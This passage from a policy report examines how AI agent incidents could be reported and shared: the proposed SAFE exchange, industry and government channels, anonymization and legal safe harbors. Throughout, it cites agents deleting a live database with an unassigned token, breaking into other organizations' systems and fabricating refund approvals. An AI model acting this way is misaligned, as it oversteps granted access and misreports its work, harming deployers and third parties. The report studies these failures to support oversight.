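An order like NHTSA's could work for the companies that sell agents, since the large vendors are few enough to name individually. The Federal Trade Commission can already order companies to file special reports, so a first version might not require a new law. The order would need triggers as easy to recognize as a deployed air bag, such as an agent deleting a live database or using a password nobody had assigned to it.

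But vendors would often know little about the failure, just as a carmaker knows little about a crash that its customer never reports. The company that lost its database has the evidence, but thousands of companies run agents, too many for a regulator to name one by one. Reaching them would require either a general law or a voluntary system that their engineers could use without asking the company first.

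## SAFE and other proposals for sharing agent incidents anonymously

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for companies to report AI incidents in confidence and learn from each other's reports. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft on August 4 and asked for comments. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about three weeks before the draft was published.

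The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes the project because companies usually investigate AI incidents internally, so the lessons stay with them. The foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent. Like NASA's system, SAFE would be confidential rather than anonymous, so it would know who filed each report.

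### What members would report

Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

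Companies would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had mistaken the target for a simulation. As under the US order on automated cars, the company would have to report the event before its cause was settled.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a wider scope that includes "agent misbehavior" and operational near misses. Both descriptions could be right if members must report the listed events but can choose whether to report others.

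Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) also quotes him arguing that ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit agents, since there is "no patch to issue" when a model uses access it should not have had. His argument is a little too strong, since fixes such as Railway's delay on deletions don't require changing the model.

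### Evidence and deadlines

Members would also have to preserve evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, tool calls, logs, configurations, credentials, approval records, model and safeguard versions, and a complete timeline. With that evidence, an investigator might be able to tell whether the refund agent had invented its 300 approvals. Many companies would need better logs before they could comply.

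The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organizations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on what it has fixed |

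OpenAI's conduct suggests that the later deadlines are realistic. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after linking its agents to the incident, and it could have published a preliminary version sooner. The duty to notify affected organizations would have made more difference, since OpenAI waited weeks before telling the Australian agencies.

The 30-day report is harder to reconcile with a confidential system. If a member has to publish the report under its own name, reporting to SAFE would bring the exposure it wanted to avoid. But the duty is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could nearly always find a legal constraint. Depending on how SAFE interprets those words, the rule could drive members away or have almost no effect. It would be simpler for the exchange to publish the findings itself, without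 naming the company.

SAFE would use the reports to look for safeguards that fail repeatedly. It could then publish tests, sample configurations and rules for detecting the same failure elsewhere. For agents that get into real systems by accident, the draft's suggestions include blocking all outgoing network connections except approved ones and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear what it is allowed to do. Most breach notices don't include practical advice like this.

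### The four test events under SAFE

| Event | Would a member have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The deletion | Probably not |
| The refunds | Probably not |
| The supplier login | Yes |
| The misdirected mail | Yes |

SAFE is most useful for the supplier login, which none of the six breach and cybersecurity laws clearly covers. It would require the purchasing company to tell the supplier promptly and send the exchange a report, but only if the company noticed the login.

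The deletion falls outside the three listed events because the agent stayed within its own company's systems and exposed nothing. That might change if the company's database were on a hosting provider's servers. PocketOS's agent deleted data at Railway using a token that nobody had given it, so a member in that position might have to report unauthorized access to a third party's system. Two companies could then suffer the same loss but have different reporting duties because one of them rented its storage.

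The refunds involve no outside system and no confidential information. The shop could presumably report them voluntarily as agent misbehavior, but it would have no more reason to do so than it has now. The same is true of the blocked command to wipe a server if near misses are reportable only when they almost became one of the listed events.

SAFE was evidently drafted with the summer's break-ins in mind. It could also cover the deletion and the refunds by adopting the broader definition in October's federal practices while keeping its own deadlines.

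### Who would run SAFE, and who has not joined

The draft invites companies that develop or deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, independent security researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". No single vendor or part of the industry is supposed to control the findings.

On September 2 the alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, a more neutral host. According to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, Nvidia stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the project. The foundation still depends partly on membership fees from technology companies, whereas NASA has no customers in the airline business. A deployer might reasonably ask who at the exchange would read its report and whether any of them worked for its vendor.

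More than 120 organizations had joined the alliance by early August. They include large companies that use AI in their own business, such as Visa and Capital One, the bank that lost the 2020 dispute over its breach report. Joining does not commit them to SAFE's duties, which are still a proposal. The list of possible members omits ordinary employees, so an engineer at a company that hasn't joined would have no obvious way to report. Few US railroads took part in a similar arrangement.

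OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when SiliconANGLE reported on the draft. Nearly all enterprise agents run on their models, so the exchange could collect many reports of a model fault that only one company could correct, and that company would have no obligation to respond. The three companies do support Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source software. They seem willing to cooperate on flaws in shared software, but reports about their own agents would be more embarrassing.

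SAFE has made little visible progress since August. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments after the move to the Linux Foundation. By early December there was no public sign that SAFE had started taking reports, so it can't yet be judged by its results.

### The missing safe harbor

Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* concludes that an opposing lawyer can demand in court the records a company preserves for SAFE.

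TinyFish is right about the risk but somewhat overstates how much SAFE adds to it. A company that expects a lawsuit must normally preserve its logs, and plaintiffs can already demand them. The added risk comes from the report, which would contain the written explanation that many lawyers try to avoid. SAFE would require a first version within four business days.

In the worked example, reporting confidentially left the shop $5,000 worse off than staying silent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is also a 5% chance that customers' lawyers obtain the report and that it adds $100,000 to what the shop has to pay. That adds $5,000 to the expected cost of reporting, which now leaves the shop $10,000 worse off than staying silent. Access to SAFE's guidance might be worth that much, but the alliance plans to publish guidance for everyone, so the shop could read it without joining.

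Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, is less worried. He told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security staff do have a strong culture of exchanging warnings about attackers. But Soriano was describing people who had chosen to discuss the project, and their general counsels may feel differently. In HiddenLayer's survey, the respondents who admitted withholding breach reports were themselves security and IT leaders.

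Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The software is a similar source of evidence, because each action the agent takes passes through it. But flight recorders are used in accident investigations, while NASA's reporting system relies mostly on what pilots choose to report. Accident investigations and NASA's system both have legal protection that SAFE lacks. NASA's system has the penalty waiver for pilots, and US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

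A private alliance can't give its members immunity from regulators or from customers who sue, but it could ask them to promise not to use SAFE reports against each other. If both companies in the supplier login case were members, the purchasing company would have less to fear from telling the supplier. The promise wouldn't help with the refunds, because the likely plaintiffs there aren't members.

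SAFE would also leave existing contracts in place. The Linux Foundation says the proposal respects members' "legal, contractual, and regulatory obligations", so a vendor's private explanation of a bug might remain confidential even from SAFE. Vendors that join could solve this by waiving confidentiality for reports to SAFE, which would require little of them and would be an early sign that they took the project seriously.

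### The developers' own channel

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under a voluntary agreement that member firms signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including model autonomy. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes.

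The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reports to a government. Companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, or if taking part could trigger a duty to report. The forum would use voluntary channels for most near misses and require reports only for events that meet a precise threshold.

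The forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting laws, because those laws would apply to them. But Wei and Heim reached a similar conclusion about near misses, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting the forum. The argument also shows a tension in SAFE, which has the deadlines of a mandatory system but promises to focus on learning rather than blame, as a voluntary system would.

The forum calls its first year promising and says shared information led to concrete safety improvements at its member firms, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. Companies that run agents are not part of the agreement, and neither are most vendors. A shop could benefit if the developer improved its model, but it would not learn that other shops had lost money to the same refund agent.

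### MITRE and the government's plans

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program for numbering software flaws, started an AI Incident Sharing program in October 2024. Organizations submit incidents, and MITRE shares protected, anonymized versions within a trusted group. Organizations that submit are considered for membership, so a company can gain access to other reports by contributing its own. This gives companies more reason to report than SAFE's open guidance does, but fewer companies see the lessons.

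Pustozerova and colleagues point out that MITRE's earlier work on reporting covers AI systems in general, not agents specifically. A form for an ordinary AI system might record one input and one output, but an agent's failure can involve dozens of steps, a memory stored a week earlier, and a second agent that did part of the work. A report that leaves these out may not explain much about the failure.

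Ezell and colleagues offer a way to organize such a report by dividing the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as how the developer trained the model), contextual factors (such as the files and tools the agent had), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). In the deletion, the agent's access to the backups would be a contextual factor, and mistaking the live database for a test copy would be a cognitive error. An exchange that sorted its reports this way could tell members whether to change their permissions or press the developer to change the model.

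The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centers already exist for banks, hospitals and other industries. Under the plan, the new center would cover threats to AI security, a description that fits an attack on an agent much better than an agent that pays refunds against policy.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has published a proposal for an AI incident reporting hub. A government hub would have a large advantage over SAFE because Congress could protect its reports by law. But it would have to persuade companies, as NASA persuaded pilots, that their reports would not reach their regulators.

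NIST has done the most to consult people about the problem, but the basic terms were still unsettled at its May 2026 workshop. There, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for incidents in which the use or malfunction of AI caused harm. The second category might be limited to harm to national security and public safety. It would exclude near misses, and under the narrower limit it would also exclude the deletion and the refunds. The federal practices in October included near misses.

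NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, describes gaps that participants saw in how organizations prepare for incidents. It lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing as future work. Sharing depends on the other two, because an exchange can share only what its members have recorded. The workshop's large attendance suggests that many organizations recognize the problem, but it doesn't show which companies would report their own failures.

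### Why removing a name is not enough

A report can reveal which company filed it even after an exchange deletes the company's name. Personal data has the same problem. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together could single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%.

In a hypothetical example involving agents, an exchange with 400 members and a public membership list publishes a report about false refund approvals at an online shop. The report names the agent's vendor and gives the month.

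| What a reader knows | Members that fit |
|---|---|
| The company is a member | 400 |
| It is an online shop | 40 |
| It uses this vendor's refund agent | 8 |
| The failure happened in May | 1 |

The reader can find the agent's users in the vendor's announcements of new customers. The month then identifies the shop, because seven of the eight started using the agent in June or later. None of these facts alone would identify the shop, and the person who removed its name might have thought the report was safe.

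Pustozerova and colleagues propose using coarse categories to protect anonymity. Suppose the exchange wrote "a consumer business" instead of "an online shop", "a customer-service agent" instead of the product's name, and "the first half of the year" instead of May. If 24 members fit that description, a reader guessing which one had the incident would have about a 4% chance of being right. But the eight shops using the faulty agent could no longer tell that the report was about that product.

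The exchange could publish the coarse version and privately warn the product's users. This is probably the best compromise, but the vendor could often still work out which shop had complained, because it has a list of its customers and may have their session records. A shop that depends on the vendor for support might worry about this more than about the public finding out.

Logs are harder to anonymize than the summary. Pustozerova and colleagues' full description of an agent can include its memory, permissions, code, messages, and connections to other agents. The standing instructions may contain the company's name, and file names can identify a client or project. Removing these details takes skill, and an automatic name remover could miss an internal product nickname that everyone in the industry recognizes.

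A log might also contain customers' records, and privacy law and any promises the company had made to those customers would still apply. SAFE asks members to preserve credentials as evidence, but they should not have to send working passwords to anyone. A central store of passwords, logs and unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target for attackers, and the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised attacks on the reporting system as a risk.

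The experts also noted that people involved in an incident may disagree about what happened. That is another reason to prefer a confidential system, whose analysts can ask follow-up questions, to a truly anonymous one.

False reports are another danger. To protect its members, an exchange might publish a category only after receiving five reports in it. In the example above, a competitor that suspected the shop could submit four false reports matching the shop's sector, vendor and month. If the exchange then published a total of five, the competitor would know that the fifth was real and came from the shop, because no other shop fits. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this kind of attack.

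SAFE's evidence rules would make the attack harder because the competitor would also have to forge logs. Checking that each report comes from a real member would help too. The exchange could also blur its totals by adding a small random number to each, but this works badly for rare events. If there were two refund failures and the published number could be anything from zero to five, readers would learn very little.

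### What cybersecurity sharing has achieved

Most of the measured evidence on whether companies will share incidents comes from cybersecurity. US banks set up an information-sharing center in 1999, and it now has thousands of member firms worldwide. Companies clearly want to receive warnings, but membership figures don't show how many of them send any.

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, which began in 2016, lets organizations exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address an attacker used. In 2018 Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing data, though many more were receiving it. Participation later grew, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that it fell from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators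 shared fell by 93% over the same period. One reason was that a major federal contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns, so the fall isn't necessarily a sign that companies lost interest.

The program still sets a discouraging precedent for SAFE. It had legal protection that SAFE lacks, and its participants had much less to admit, because sharing an attacker's address reveals someone else's misconduct. A company that reports 300 false approvals is describing its own failure, so fewer companies would probably send such reports, although nobody has measured the difference for agents.

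Better evidence on usefulness comes from Bouwman and colleagues' *Helping hands* (2022), a study of a volunteer group that formed during the pandemic to share warnings about online scams. The group had more than 4,000 members, but most of the information it distributed came from existing industry sources. Other security tools had already flagged 58.4% of the web domains on its blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, the subject the group had formed to cover.

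The group was therefore most useful where it collected information nobody else had. Near misses with agents would qualify, since companies hardly ever publish them. This is an inference from one community that tracked scam websites, and agent failures are harder to check than web addresses. But it suggests that an exchange should use its limited staff to collect near misses before gathering more reports of break-ins that already made the news.

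Verizon's annual report on data breaches is the most encouraging precedent. It combines incidents from dozens of contributors using VERIS, a shared vocabulary for recording who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 security incidents, including 12,195 confirmed breaches. Counting how often stolen passwords or misdirected messages led to a breach doesn't require the victims' names.

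Many of the contributors are investigators, insurers and public agencies that see incidents at many organizations. They can supply data without each victim deciding to file a report, and having many clients helps them keep each one anonymous. Vendors and incident-response firms could do the same for agent incidents if their contracts allowed it. The results would not give a true failure rate, since the companies that hire investigators are not a random sample.

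VERIS would also need changes. It has a category for messages sent to the wrong person, which covers the misdirected mail, but it sorts the people responsible into outsiders, insiders and business partners. If an analyst recorded the deletion as an insider's error, the record would not show that software had chosen the action. Adding a field for AI agents would take little work, and a company could start using it internally before any exchange existed.

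### The 2015 act and its gaps

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing the United States has to a safe harbor for this kind of exchange. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or the government, if they follow its rules. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public-records requests. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

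The protection doesn't cover the failure itself. The act might stop someone from suing a bank for sharing a report about its refund agent, but customers could still sue over the refunds. The act's definitions also focus on threats to the security of information systems. The supplier login has a fair chance of qualifying because it shows how an agent got past a security control. It's doubtful that the deletion would qualify, since the agent used a valid credential and no attacker was involved. The refunds probably wouldn't qualify unless the false approvals exposed a weakness that someone could exploit.

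Even this limited protection has been unreliable. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and in early 2026 extended it only until September 30 of that year. A company should confirm that the act is in force before relying on it. A lawyer asked to approve years of reporting to SAFE would have good reason to hesitate, because Congress has been renewing the act for only months at a time.

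Some sharing can happen without the act. Banks shared information for 16 years before it existed, though they were mostly warning each other about criminals. To cover agent incidents, Congress would need to add unauthorized actions by a company's own software to the act's definitions. It would also need to keep the report itself out of lawsuits while leaving customers free to use the underlying logs. The shop's customers could then recover their losses, and its lawyer would have one less reason to tell engineers not to keep written records.
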